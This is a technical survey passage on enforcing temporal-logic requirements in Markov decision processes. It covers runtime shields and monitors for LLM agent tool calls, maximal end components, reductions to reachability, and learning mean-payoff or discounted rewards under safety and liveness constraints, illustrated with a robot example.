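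*MENTOR* (2026) comes closer to a synthesized shield. It enforces procedural manuals for complex workflows. It controls the order of steps with strategy templates derived from temporal requirements. A strategy template describes many winning strategies at once through local conditions, such as moves the agent must never make and moves it can't put off forever. An automated solver checks the arguments of tool calls against constraints. MENTOR blocks tool calls that violate the manual and advises the model on how to make progress. Its developers tested it on several open-weights and proprietary agents and report better performance and more reliable compliance. The guarantee covers only the formal version of the manual, so the shield would not detect a mistake in translating the manual into logic.

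*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a simpler system, Agent-C, a runtime monitor that doesn't compute a winning region. It records all the tool calls so far and checks whether adding the next one would break a rule. For example, if a rule requires authentication before access to an account, an access call without earlier authentication fails the check.

A monitor is enough for rules like this one. If the agent can always stop calling tools without breaking a rule, it can never get trapped, so every state that isn't yet a violation is safe. Planning ahead matters when a call creates an obligation that the agent may be unable to meet. Suppose an agent that locks a customer's account must unlock it within three calls. The unlocking tool might fail, so the agent is in the same position as the robot that goes "forward" to the workshop. A monitor would approve the lock,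 but a shield that models such failures would block it unless the agent had another sure way to unlock the account in time.

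## End components: where a run can stay forever

A shield keeps the robot safe but also lets it sit at the dock forever. Suppose the robot must also keep visiting the workshop, which adds the liveness requirement G F w to its three-step rule. A deadline for each visit could enforce this, unless chance can delay a visit indefinitely. When satisfaction with probability 1 is enough, a more direct method is to look for the parts of the product MDP where a run can stay forever.

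### Closed and connected

An end component of an MDP is a pair (E, A_E). E is a nonempty set of states, and A_E(s) is a nonempty set of allowed actions for each state s in E. The pair must meet two conditions:

- Closed: if a is in A_E(s), then Post(s, a) ⊆ E, so no allowed action can take the agent out of E.
- Connected: for any two states s and t in E, the agent has a positive probability of getting from s to t by some sequence of allowed actions.

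The robot's four safe states and the six actions of its operating envelope form an end component. The dock alone, with the action "stay", also forms one.

The definition resembles that of a strongly connected component (SCC), a largest possible set of states with a path from each state to every other. But an SCC requires only that each path be possible, and ignores where else the actions along it might lead. The robot's five live states form an SCC because "direct" in (workshop, 2) leads back to the dock nine times in ten, but they don't form an end component because both actions in (workshop, 2) can also break the rule. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest end components as a generalization of two older notions. Without randomness they are SCCs, and without choices they are the sets of states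 that a random process can enter but never leave.

A winning region need not be an end component. Suppose the dock has a one-way chute to a second dock in the basement, where the robot can only stay. The proposition d holds at both docks, so the winning region for the three-step rule now has five states, and the chute is a permitted action. The region is not an end component because the robot can't come back up. It contains two end components, one upstairs and one in the basement, and the chute belongs to neither. The violating state is also an end component, since the robot can never leave it, but it lies outside the winning region.

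### Finding the maximal end components

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because none of its actions can leave it and the agent can get from one part to the other through the shared state. As *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) notes, each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component (MEC), an end component that no larger one contains.

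An MDP therefore has at most as many MECs as states. The total number of end components can be exponential, as Svoreňová and colleagues point out. If a dock has 20 side rooms that the robot can enter and leave only through the dock, each selection of rooms, together with the dock, forms a different end component, so there are more than a million end components, of which only one is maximal.

The basic algorithm for finding the MECs alternates between the two conditions:

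1. Find the SCCs of the remaining states and actions.
2. Delete every action that can lead out of its state's SCC.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left, then every action that can lead to a deleted state. Repeat this step until it deletes nothing more.
4. If step 2 or 3 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise, the remaining SCCs and their actions are the MECs.

The algorithm never deletes part of an end component, because every end component lies inside one SCC and its actions can't leave it.

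In the robot's full product (without the chute), the first round finds two SCCs, one containing the five live states and the other the violating state. The algorithm deletes "forward" in (corridor, 2) and both actions in (workshop, 2) because they can lead from the live states to the violating state. This leaves (workshop, 2) with no actions, so the algorithm removes it, along with "forward" in (corridor, 1) and "direct" in (workshop, 1), which can lead to it. The second round deletes nothing. One MEC is the violating state, and the other consists of the four safe states with all six actions of the envelope. With the chute, the algorithm would also delete the chute action, which the envelope keeps.

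The running time depends on n, the number of states plus state-action pairs, and m, the number of transitions. Finding SCCs takes linear time, and each round except the last deletes something, so the basic algorithm needs at most about n · m steps. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* reduced this to n². *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) gives the best bound at that time as the smaller of n² and m^1.5. A year later, Chatterjee and colleagues presented a randomized algorithm with expected running time linear in m, up to logarithmic factors, and left open whether a deterministic algorithm could improve on the older bounds.

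Model checkers such as Storm and PRISM often work with compact encodings of sets of states instead of lists of states, and in that setting an earlier evaluation found the basic algorithm faster than rivals with better theoretical bounds. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) speeds up the basic algorithm by deleting some actions before all the SCCs are complete. When the new algorithm picks a state v, it computes the set of states reachable from v. An action that can enter this set from outside can't belong to any end component, because no path leads back out. In the robot's product, if the algorithm happened to start with the violating state, it could delete all three actions leading there at once. On 368 benchmark problems with a limit of 240 seconds each, the new algorithm solved 19 more than the basic one and was 3.81 times faster on average on the 149 that both solved.

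### Where every run ends up

End components matter because of a theorem usually credited to Luca de Alfaro's work in the late 1990s. Whatever strategy an agent follows in a finite MDP, however much memory or randomness it uses, with probability 1 the states it visits infinitely often and the actions it takes infinitely often in each of them form an end component.

To see why, let E be the set of states the run visits infinitely often, and A_E(s) the set of actions it takes infinitely often in s. There are finitely many states and actions, so E isn't empty, and after some step the run takes only actions in A_E.

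The pair is closed with probability 1. Suppose an action a in A_E(s) leads from s to state t with probability p > 0. Even a strategy with memory can't influence the random outcome once it has picked a, so the probability that the next k uses of a in s all fail to reach t is (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. So if the run uses a in s infinitely often, then with probability 1 it also visits t infinitely often, and t is in E.

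The pair is also connected. For any two states s and t in E, once the run has taken its last action outside A_E, it still visits s and later t. The part of the run between these visits is a path from s to t that uses only actions in A_E.

The words "with probability 1" are necessary because there are exceptions, such as the run on which "direct" fails forever, which has probability 0. In the original MDP, that run stays in the workshop, but the workshop with "direct" isn't an end component, because "direct" can lead to the dock. Svoreňová and colleagues state the theorem for every run, which is slightly too strong.

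Conversely, in any end component, an agent that picks uniformly among the allowed actions visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. From each state, its chance of reaching any given target within |E| steps is at least some positive minimum. If it misses, it is still inside the component and has at least the same chance again. For instance, the robot starts a workshop trip with probability 1/3 at each decision at the dock, so the probability that 20 such decisions in a row include no trip is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003.

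### Accepting end components

An end component of the product is accepting if the agent can satisfy the specification with probability 1 by choosing suitably among the allowed actions. Often it is enough to choose at random and visit everything forever. If that satisfies the specification, the component accepts as a whole, which is easy to check:

| Condition of the automaton | The component accepts as a whole if |
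| --- | --- |
| Büchi, with set B | it contains a state whose automaton part is in B |
| Rabin, with pairs (Jᵢ, Kᵢ) | for some i, it contains no state with automaton part in Jᵢ and at least one with automaton part in Kᵢ |
| Parity | the smallest color on its transitions is even |

For the robot, G F w adds no states to the product, because the robot's place already determines whether the last letter contained w. The run has to visit (workshop, 1) or (workshop, 2) infinitely often. This condition also enforces the three-step rule, since a robot that has broken the rule stays in the violating state forever.

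The next table shows the test's result for the largest end component on each possible set of safe states. For comparison, the last column replaces G F w with F G d, which requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock for good.

| States | Allowed actions | Accepts as a whole for G F w | Accepts as a whole for F G d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (dock, 0) | stay | no | yes |
| (dock, 0), (corridor, 1) | stay, go, back | no | no |
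| (dock, 0), (workshop, 1), (corridor, 2) | stay, shortcut, careful, back | yes | no |
| all four | all six | yes | no |

With a Büchi condition, an accepting end component stays accepting when it is enlarged, so an algorithm needs to check only the maximal end components (MECs). For G F w, the four safe states form one accepting component, even though it contains a smaller component, the dock with "stay", that is not accepting.

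Rabin and parity conditions can also require the run to stop visiting certain states, so a component may fail the condition even if a smaller one inside it satisfies it. A robot that roams at random through all four states violates F G d with probability 1. But it can walk to the dock and stay there, so the large component is accepting, though not as a whole. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, call a component "good" if it accepts as a whole and "weakly good" if it contains a good one. One of their examples has two good components joined by a state that the agent may visit only finitely often, so the agent can move between them for a while but must eventually stay in one.

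An algorithm can find the hidden components by decomposing repeatedly. For a Rabin condition, it takes each pair in turn, deletes the states in Jᵢ and looks for an MEC of what remains that contains a state in Kᵢ. For a parity condition, it checks the smallest color in each MEC. If that color is even, the MEC is accepting. If it is odd, the algorithm deletes every action that can produce that color, decomposes what is left and checks again.

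For F G d, the automaton from the section on product models gives color 2 to every step that ends at the dock and color 1 to every other step. The smallest color in the four-state component is 1, so the algorithm deletes "go", "shortcut" and "careful". Only the dock with "stay" remains after the next decomposition, and its only color is 2.

### From temporal logic to reachability

Let Acc be the set of all product states that belong to an accepting end component. The best probability of satisfying an LTL formula φ equals the best probability of reaching this set:

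max Pr(φ) = max Pr(F Acc)

The maximum on the left is over strategies in the original MDP, and the one on the right is over strategies in the product. (The automaton must be deterministic or good for MDPs.)

The left side is at least as large as the right side because an agent that has reached Acc can switch to a strategy that satisfies φ with probability 1 from there. For the other direction, the limit theorem implies that under any strategy, the states and actions that the run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the run satisfies φ, that end component accepts as a whole, so the run has entered Acc. The probability of satisfying φ therefore can't exceed the probability of reaching Acc.

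Reaching a set is a much simpler goal than satisfying an arbitrary formula, because the agent achieves it at a definite moment. The best probabilities x(s) satisfy x(s) = 1 in Acc, x(s) = 0 where the agent can't reach Acc, and elsewhere

x(s) = max_a Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

where the sum is over all next states s′. Suppose somebody switches on the robot's controller when the robot is already in (workshop, 2). "Direct" takes it into the accepting component with probability 0.9, and "careful" is certain to break the rule. The best probability of keeping the rule and visiting the workshop forever is therefore 0.9. From any of the four safe states it is 1. If a designer only wants to know where probability 1 is achievable, *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* gives a linear-time method that starts from the MECs.

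The reduction splits a strategy into two parts. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) computes one policy that travels to an accepting MEC and another that stays there and keeps visiting the accepting states. It uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which avoid the need to search inside the MECs. An accepting component excludes any action that might take the agent out of it and into a trap, however low the action's cost.

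Other goals can also be pursued in the first part. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, consider a robot arm that can hand control to a human operator. In their example, the arm moves a large object successfully 50% of the time on its own and 75% of the time under the operator. They replace the temporal-logic formula with the goal of reaching the accepting components, and weigh the probability of success against the operator's effort.

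A similar reduction works when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, let an adversarial environment choose the probabilities from given ranges. For a fixed agent policy, they search for the components in which the environment can make a parity condition fail with probability 1. The guaranteed probability of success is then the probability of avoiding those components when the environment acts to minimize it.

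The results above concern almost-sure and threshold satisfaction. Inside an accepting component that excludes violations, the agent keeps its safety rule on every run, because no allowed action leads out of the component. It meets a recurring requirement with probability 1, but not necessarily on every run. Křetínský and colleagues give an example in which a strategy satisfies a parity condition almost surely, but no strategy satisfies it on every run.

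### Exploring without falling out

End components suit safe exploration because no allowed action takes the agent out of one, and the agent can get back to every state inside it. It can therefore sample every allowed action as often as it needs to without a restart. This provides the repeated visits that the convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes.

A safe region alone doesn't provide this. The robot with the chute never breaks its three-step rule in the basement, but it can no longer learn about the workshop or satisfy G F w. An agent that explores within the upstairs component avoids both problems, because the component's actions don't include the chute.

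Being able to return also lets the agent measure probabilities. Under the relaxed rule that allows three steps away from the dock, for instance, "direct" is safe after each shortcut, so the robot can try it repeatedly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, it has to try "direct" k times to estimate the success rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − γ, where

k ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

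For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, that is 1,060 tries. The robot can make all of them without risk to the rule.

Křetínský and colleagues apply the same inequality to a whole end component. They show how to use a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities to compute how long an agent must explore at random to estimate all the probabilities to a given accuracy. Their bound is exponential in the number of states, and random exploration can be that slow. Suppose 20 rooms lie in a row, and each has one action that leads onward and one that leads back to the first room. An agent that chooses at random needs about two million steps on average to get through them all, while an agent that plans its route needs 20. Since the designer has to know the possible transitions anyway to compute the component, planning towards rarely tried actions seems better.

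While exploring, the robot can use every action in the accepting component, including "stay", as long as it keeps returning to the workshop.

The definition of an end component refers only to the support, so, as Křetínský and colleagues note, two MDPs with the same possible transitions have the same end components, whatever the probabilities. Which end components are accepting depends only on the support and the automaton, so a designer can compute Acc before the agent has learned any probabilities. The transition probabilities affect only the chance of reaching Acc, and only when that chance is strictly between 0 and 1.

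But a change in the support can change the result completely. If "back" has the one-in-a-billion chance of failure considered earlier, the only end component without a violation is the dock with "stay", which isn't accepting for G F w. By the reduction, the best probability of keeping the three-step rule and visiting the workshop infinitely often falls from 1 to 0. If the robot kept making trips, it would eventually break the rule, although the probability of breaking it within a thousand trips by "shortcut", "careful" and "back" is only about one in a million.

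## Learning when a requirement must be met again and again

In an accepting end component, the robot can keep visiting the workshop forever, but it still has to decide how often to go. Suppose that it earns 1 point for every step on which it stays at the dock and nothing on any other step. It must keep its three-step rule and visit the workshop infinitely often. A robot that always stays earns the most but fails the requirement. A robot that stays K times, makes the three-step trip by "shortcut", "careful" and "back", and repeats this forever meets the requirement and earns an average of

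K / (K + 3)

points per step. With K = 297, the average is 0.99.

To reach an average of exactly 1, the robot has to wait longer and longer between trips. If it stays once before the first trip, twice before the second and so on, its average after n trips is (n + 1)/(n + 7), which approaches 1. This strategy needs infinite memory because the robot has to remember n, which grows without limit. No strategy with finite memory can do as well, because if it visits the workshop infinitely often with probability 1, it does so with a positive long-run frequency, and every visit takes three steps that earn no reward.

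Randomness can replace the counter. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability 1/298 whenever it is at the dock, it stays 297 times per trip on average and again earns 0.99, without any memory. However, it could in principle stay at the dock forever, so it meets the requirement with probability 1, but not on every possible run.

### Long-run averages

Křetínský and colleagues study this kind of problem with the mean payoff as the measure of reward:

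MP = lim inf (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n as n grows

The lim inf is the limit of the averages if they converge, or the lowest level they keep returning to if they fluctuate forever.

Neither the mean payoff nor a parity condition depends on any finite beginning of the run. An agent can therefore explore for a million steps and still achieve the best possible average afterwards, as long as it hasn't left the end component. With discounted rewards, early steps count most, so the same exploration would greatly reduce the agent's return.

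The designer knows the support of each action and a lower bound π_min on all the nonzero transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know the probabilities or the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. It sees a transition's reward when it makes that transition. Before learning starts, an algorithm uses only the support of each action to delete every state from which the agent can't guarantee the parity condition, surely or almost surely as required.

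### Why filtering first is not enough

For a safety specification, the designer can remove the unsafe actions and then let any learning algorithm choose among the rest. Křetínský and colleagues say that this two-phase approach doesn't work for parity conditions, where the agent has to interleave learning with satisfying the condition.

In the robot example, a filter that removes only unsafe actions keeps "stay", and a learner that maximizes the average reward will then never leave the dock. If the filter also rules out every loop that avoids the workshop, as the memoryless permissive strategy does in the corner-visiting experiment, it must remove both "stay" and "go". That leaves only trips to the workshop, which earn no reward. A fixed list of allowed actions can't express the good strategies, which use "stay" almost always but occasionally leave the dock.

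### Meeting the requirement with probability 1

For an end component that accepts as a whole, Křetínský and colleagues construct a finite-memory strategy with three steps:

1. Choose among the allowed actions at random for a fixed number of steps, counting the outcomes and recording the rewards.
2. Compute the memoryless policy with the highest mean payoff in the estimated model.
3. Repeat forever: follow this policy for a long time, then choose at random for N steps, where N is the number of states.

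The random steps in the third part ensure that the agent keeps meeting the requirement. In N random steps, the agent reaches any given state with probability at least (π_min/|A|)ᴺ, where |A| is the number of actions, so by the argument in the previous section it visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The robot has four safe states, and if it takes four random steps starting at the dock, it reaches the workshop with probability 55/81, or about 0.68. These interruptions can reduce performance by as little as the designer likes, because the agent can follow the good policy for longer between them.

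The strategy guarantees that the agent meets the parity condition with probability 1 and that, with probability at least 1 − γ, its mean payoff is within ε of the best possible. The designer can choose any positive ε and γ.

The exploration this takes may be enormous. For the computed policy to be within ε of the best, the proof requires every estimated probability to be accurate to about

ε · π_min / (24 · N)

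The factor π_min appears because small probabilities can have large effects on an average. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and leaves the first with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.002 at each step. It spends two thirds of its time in the first room. Raising the first probability by just 0.003, to 0.004, would reduce that share to one third.

With six states and ε = π_min = 0.1, the allowed error is about 0.00007. By the Hoeffding bound from the previous section, the agent needs about 550 million tries to estimate a single probability this accurately with 99% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, and many MDPs need far fewer tries. But Křetínský and colleagues report no experiments, so their result shows what is possible in principle but isn't yet a practical method.

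If the component is only partly accepting, the agent first explores the whole component. It then picks the fully accepting part with the highest estimated payoff, moves at random until it reaches that part, and follows the strategy above inside it.

An agent with infinite memory can do better in a component that accepts as a whole. It alternates between learning and using what it has learned, in phases of increasing length. Its estimates keep improving while learning takes up a shrinking share of its time, so it achieves the best mean payoff with probability 1.

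### Meeting it on every run

Sure satisfaction is harder when the profitable behaviour depends on luck. Suppose the shortcut is now unreliable, and leads to the workshop or the corridor with equal probability. Each use of it earns 1 point, and all other steps earn nothing. The robot must either settle at the dock for good or visit the workshop infinitely often:

F G d or G F w

The three-step rule still forbids "forward", so the shortcut is the only way to the workshop. A robot that always takes the shortcut earns 0.4 points per step on average, since a trip takes three steps if the shortcut works and two if it misses. The robot also meets the requirement with probability 1. But on the run where the shortcut misses every time, the robot keeps leaving the dock and never reaches the workshop. Staying at the dock forever is sure to meet the requirement but earns nothing.

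Křetínský and colleagues combine the two behaviors. The agent follows the infinite-memory strategy and checks from time to time whether the run has visited a state with the smallest color, which is even. If the run hasn't visited one since the last check, the agent switches permanently to a strategy that is sure to satisfy the condition.

For example, the robot could require itself to reach the workshop within the first 8 trips, then again within the next 9, then within the next 10 and so on. If it ever fails, it stays at the dock forever. The probability that this ever happens is at most

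2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻¹⁰ + … = 2⁻⁷

or about 0.8%. Every run satisfies the requirement, because a robot that fails a check settles at the dock, and a robot that passes every check visits the workshop infinitely often.

The switch has to be permanent, because if the robot only rested at the dock for a while and then tried again, the run where the shortcut always misses would still violate the requirement.

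The limits also have to grow. A safety specification that a finite automaton can track would need a fixed limit m on consecutive misses, after which the robot could never leave the dock again. But a robot that keeps taking the shortcut will, with probability 1, eventually miss m times in a row. With m = 10, this takes 2,046 trips on average. So whatever the robot learns under such a specification, its mean payoff is 0 with probability 1, compared with 0.4 for the strategy above on at least 99% of runs. Křetínský and colleagues state, without giving an example, that reducing parity to safety, as Bernet and colleagues do, can put the learned strategy arbitrarily far from the optimum. In the robot example, the reduction loses all the reward, however large m is.

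### Why the guarantees can't be stronger

The results for a single end component depend on how strictly the agent must satisfy the condition, how much memory it has, and whether the component accepts as a whole.

| Condition holds | Memory | Accepting part | Mean payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| with probability 1 | finite | whole component or part of it | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
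| with probability 1 | infinite | whole component | the best, with probability 1 |
| on every run | infinite | whole component | the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| on every run | infinite | part of the component | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |

"The best" means the highest expected mean payoff of any strategy that satisfies the condition in the required sense.

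Křetínský and colleagues prove with small examples that none of these guarantees can be improved in general. With finite memory, an agent can distinguish only finitely many estimates. Bad luck while learning may also leave it with a wrong estimate, which it may never correct because it can't keep collecting evidence forever. This is true even without a parity condition.

An agent that must satisfy the requirement on every run can't always get the best payoff with probability 1, as the unreliable shortcut shows. If the shortcut always misses, the robot must at some point stop leaving the dock. By then the shortcut has missed some finite number of times m, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ. So every strategy that is sure to satisfy the requirement has a positive probability of giving up the reward.

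When only parts of the component accept, the agent may have to commit to one of them. In the previous section's example with two good components, the agent has some probability of picking the wrong one when it must stop comparing them. It also can't achieve the exact optimum with high probability, because however long it explores, the two payoffs may be too close to tell apart. Infinite memory doesn't help, because the agent must still stop comparing after finitely many steps.

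The problem gets worse in an MDP with several maximal end components, where the agent may be unable to return from one to another. Suppose the robot has the one-way chute to the basement and only has to visit some dock infinitely often. It can't find out what rewards the basement offers without giving up all the rewards upstairs. The guarantee of Křetínský and colleagues therefore applies to whichever component the robot ends up in. If the robot stays there, its average reward will, with high probability, be close to the best available in that component.

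When the agent gives up in one component, its fallback strategy may take it into another. To keep this guarantee, the agent must then start learning again. Otherwise, unlucky runs from several components could collect in a single one and make up more than a fraction γ of the runs there.

Křetínský and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose its final component. They suggest a comparison with the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller must reach a road to find out whether it is blocked.

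### Discounted rewards

Wen and Topcu studied the same conflict with discounted rewards in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). In their stochastic games, an agent faces an opponent and random outcomes, and must satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. The formula must be expressible as a deterministic Büchi automaton. They show that for every ε > 0 there is a memoryless strategy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns a discounted reward within ε of the optimum.

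The first robot in this section shows why memory isn't needed. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the dock forever is worth 10 points. If the robot takes the reliable shortcut with probability p at each decision at the dock and otherwise stays, its expected return from the dock is

(1 − p) / (0.1 + 0.171 · p)

This is about 9.73 for p = 0.01 and 9.97 for p = 0.001. The robot visits the workshop infinitely often with probability 1 for every positive p.

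This trick fails for requirements that limit how often something may happen. Suppose the robot earns points only on trips but must eventually settle at the dock (F G d). If a memoryless robot has any chance of leaving the dock, it will leave infinitely often, so to meet the requirement it must never leave, and it earns nothing. A robot with a step counter can make trips for 50 steps and then stay at the dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loses about 0.5% of the return. F G d has no deterministic Büchi automaton, so Wen and Topcu's result doesn't cover it. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (2015) covers the wider class of Rabin conditions for known games. It gives an exact criterion for when memoryless strategies can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and constructs a finite-memory strategy when they can't.

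Wen and Topcu build on the R-MAX algorithm to learn a near-optimal strategy. R-MAX assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent has rarely tried, then computes the best policy under this assumption. If that policy uses unfamiliar actions, the agent gathers data about them. Otherwise, it uses actions whose consequences are already well known. Wen and Topcu's version finds an ε-optimal strategy with high probability, although neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities are known at the start.

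The method still requires knowing which transitions are possible, because it computes the winning states in advance. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out this limitation and doesn't assume such knowledge. It turns a parity condition into rewards and discount factors, so that maximizing the return also maximizes the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula. But the reward then can't also encode a separate objective, and an agent without knowledge of the possible transitions can't know in advance which moves are safe.

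*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) keeps a separate external reward. It uses a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards based on the history, to prioritize the temporal requirement over the external average reward. The resulting policy is within ε of the best external average. The result concerns absolute liveness specifications, such as G F w, which stay satisfied when any finite history is added in front. Early mistakes in training therefore can't violate the requirement by themselves. However, if no policy has a positive chance of meeting the requirement, the optimal policy maximizes only the external reward, so a designer has to check separately that the requirement is achievable.

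### Nudging a trained policy towards its obligations

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) starts from a policy already trained for reward alone. A shield adjusts the policy's action probabilities as it runs. Using the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

Like MENTOR, the shield uses a strategy template, which puts three kinds of conditions on the agent's moves:

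- Unsafe: the agent must never make this move.
- Co-live: the agent may make this move only finitely often.
- Live group: if the agent visits the states where these moves start infinitely often, it must also make at least one of the moves infinitely often.

Every strategy that obeys all the conditions satisfies the specification. For G F w with the reliable shortcut, the template needs the usual unsafe moves and one live group, which contains only "shortcut" at the dock. Since all the safe ways out lead back to the dock, the robot passes through it infinitely often and must keep returning to the workshop. The condition sets no deadline, so unlike a fixed list of allowed actions, it can permit a wait of any finite length.

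At each step, the trained policy proposes a probability μ(a) for every action a. The shield replaces this with a score:

| Move | Score |
| --- | --- |
| unsafe | 0 |
| co-live | μ(a) − g · (number of times the agent has made this move) |
| in a live group | μ(a) + g · (number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last used the group) |
| any other | μ(a) |

The number g (γ in Anand and colleagues' notation) controls how strongly the shield interferes. The shield sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again.

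Each use of a co-live move lowers its score by g, so the shield permanently blocks the move after at most about 1/g uses. For example, if the robot must eventually settle at the dock and the trained policy takes the shortcut half the time, then with g = 0.01 the shortcut's score reaches zero after 50 uses.

For a live group, the pressure builds up until the agent gives in. Suppose that the trained policy stays at the dock with probability 0.98 and chooses "go" and "shortcut" with probability 0.01 each. With 1 point for each stay and θ = 0.001, the effect of g is as follows:

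| g | Average number of decisions at the dock per trip to the workshop | Average points per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no shield | 100 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.57 |

Even without the shield, this robot visits the workshop infinitely often with probability 1. Anand and colleagues note that this holds for every policy that gives each action a positive probability in a suitable strongly connected region. In such a region, the shield therefore mainly makes the visits more frequent. It can also guarantee them on every run, not just with probability 1, because the threshold eventually removes every alternative. Under the settings above with g = 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut after at most 9,990 other decisions at the dock.

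An operator can change g during the run, for instance to send a robot to its charger more urgently when the battery is low. With discounted rewards, it makes sense to start with a small g and raise it later, when the rewards the robot gives up have little weight.

Anand and colleagues prove that small enough values of g and θ keep the loss of reward below any given ε. For discounted rewards, this requires that the agent can satisfy the specification from every state. For average rewards, the states must also form a strongly connected component, and if the specification is a parity condition, the agent must be able to get from any state with an unfavourable color to one with a favourable color that outweighs it.

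The robot with the unreliable shortcut doesn't meet this requirement if every run has to satisfy the specification. A template's conditions apply only to the agent's own moves, so it can't express "give up after too many misses". It therefore has to make the shortcut co-live, and the robot settles at the dock after at most about 1/g uses, even if most of them succeed. In the same situation, the strategy of Křetínský and colleagues gives up less than 1% of the time because it takes the outcomes into account.

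According to another theorem, suitable parameters can achieve any frequency of required visits up to 1. This is too strong as stated, since the robot can't be in the workshop on more than one step in three. The proof seems to support a rate of up to about one visit every N steps, where N is the number of states.

For their main experiment, Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids, each between 5 and 13 cells wide, with random walls. They trained a policy on each grid to maximize the average reward, then required the robot to visit certain target cells infinitely often. In 189 grids, the distance between the rewards and the targets was 70% to 90% of the grid's width. In the other 194, it was 10% to 20%. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

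The comparison method made the trained policy more random, so the robot would reach the targets by chance. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the targets much more often. Adding more randomness couldn't raise the frequency of visits above a very low level, because the robot wandered everywhere, not just towards the targets. Increasing g led to more visits but lower rewards, and the trade-off was steeper when the targets were far away.

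Random wandering is a weak baseline, and Anand and colleagues didn't compare their shield with the closest existing ones because they had no access to those tools. They also tested it on a simulated lunar lander whose trained policy landed safely but not always on the pad. The shield, which used a grid in place of the continuous positions, was meant to guide the lander to the pad. They published only recordings of this test, without success rates.

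Templates are also easy to change during a run. If a new requirement is added, an algorithm can combine its template with the current one and resolve any conflicts, as long as the agent can still satisfy both from its current state. If a motor fails permanently, the shield marks the corresponding moves as unsafe. If it fails only briefly, the shield leaves those moves out until the motor works again.

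## Allowing a small probability of failure

Most of the methods so far enforce the robot's safety rule on every possible run. If "back" fails once in a billion times, they allow the robot only to stay at the dock. If every behavior carries some risk, no strategy qualifies.

The alternative is threshold satisfaction. The designer picks a number p and requires

Pr(the run ever violates the rule) ≤ p

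With p = 0.01, the robot with the slightly unreliable "back" can make about ten million trips by "shortcut", "careful" and "back" before it has to settle at the dock. It has to stop eventually because the threshold applies to the whole run.

Sure satisfaction can be checked one run at a time, but a limit on the probability of failure applies to the policy as a whole. For example, a single corridor trip ("go", "forward", "direct") breaks the robot's rule with probability 0.1. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the robot does, so a fixed list of safe actions no longer describes all the safe behavior.

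### Actions that are safe only separately

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) still tried to give the agent a list of allowed actions. They looked for permissive strategies, which they call permissive schedulers, that allow a set of actions in each state such that every memoryless strategy choosing from these sets meets the threshold. The agent can then learn within these sets as it would in an operating envelope.

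In their first example, an MDP has two states with two actions each, and the threshold for the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.3. One of the four combinations of actions reaches it with probability 0.36, and the other three are safe. Each action belongs to some safe combination, but a permissive strategy that allows all four actions also allows the unsafe combination. The designer has to exclude one of the two actions in the unsafe combination, which also rules out one of the safe combinations.

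Listing the conflicts instead of giving up actions doesn't scale. Suppose n states in a row lead to a bad state. In each, one action moves on for certain, and the other moves on with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a safe exit. If the threshold is 0.5^(n/2 + 1), using the certain move in any n/2 states pushes the probability of reaching the bad state above the threshold, but using it in one fewer does not. For n = 20, that gives 184,756 minimal conflicts.

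Junges and colleagues therefore compute one safe permissive strategy at a time. They use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints. For each state s and action a, the solver decides whether to allow a in s, and it also picks a number r(s), an upper bound on the risk from s:

- r(s) = 1 in every bad state, and r(s₀) ≤ p in the initial state.
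- Each state has at least one allowed action.
- If a is allowed in s, then r(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′).

The algorithm then repeats four steps. It finds a safe permissive strategy that allows at least one strategy not yet considered, runs Q-learning inside it, computes a lower bound on the cost of any strategy from the costs observed so far, and stops if the best strategy found is good enough or its cost matches the bound. In the worst case it goes through every safe strategy.

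The results depended heavily on the task. In a grid where a robot must avoid a janitor (625 states, threshold 0.1), the first permissive strategy already contained the best safe one, with a cost of 88.6. In a model of a semi-autonomous explorer that must keep contact with its controller (1,495 states, threshold 0.12), the best cost fell from 163.1 after the first round to 78.2 after the seventh, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The lower bound for this model was only 0.42 because it does not account for safety, and the lowest-cost unsafe plan is never to communicate.

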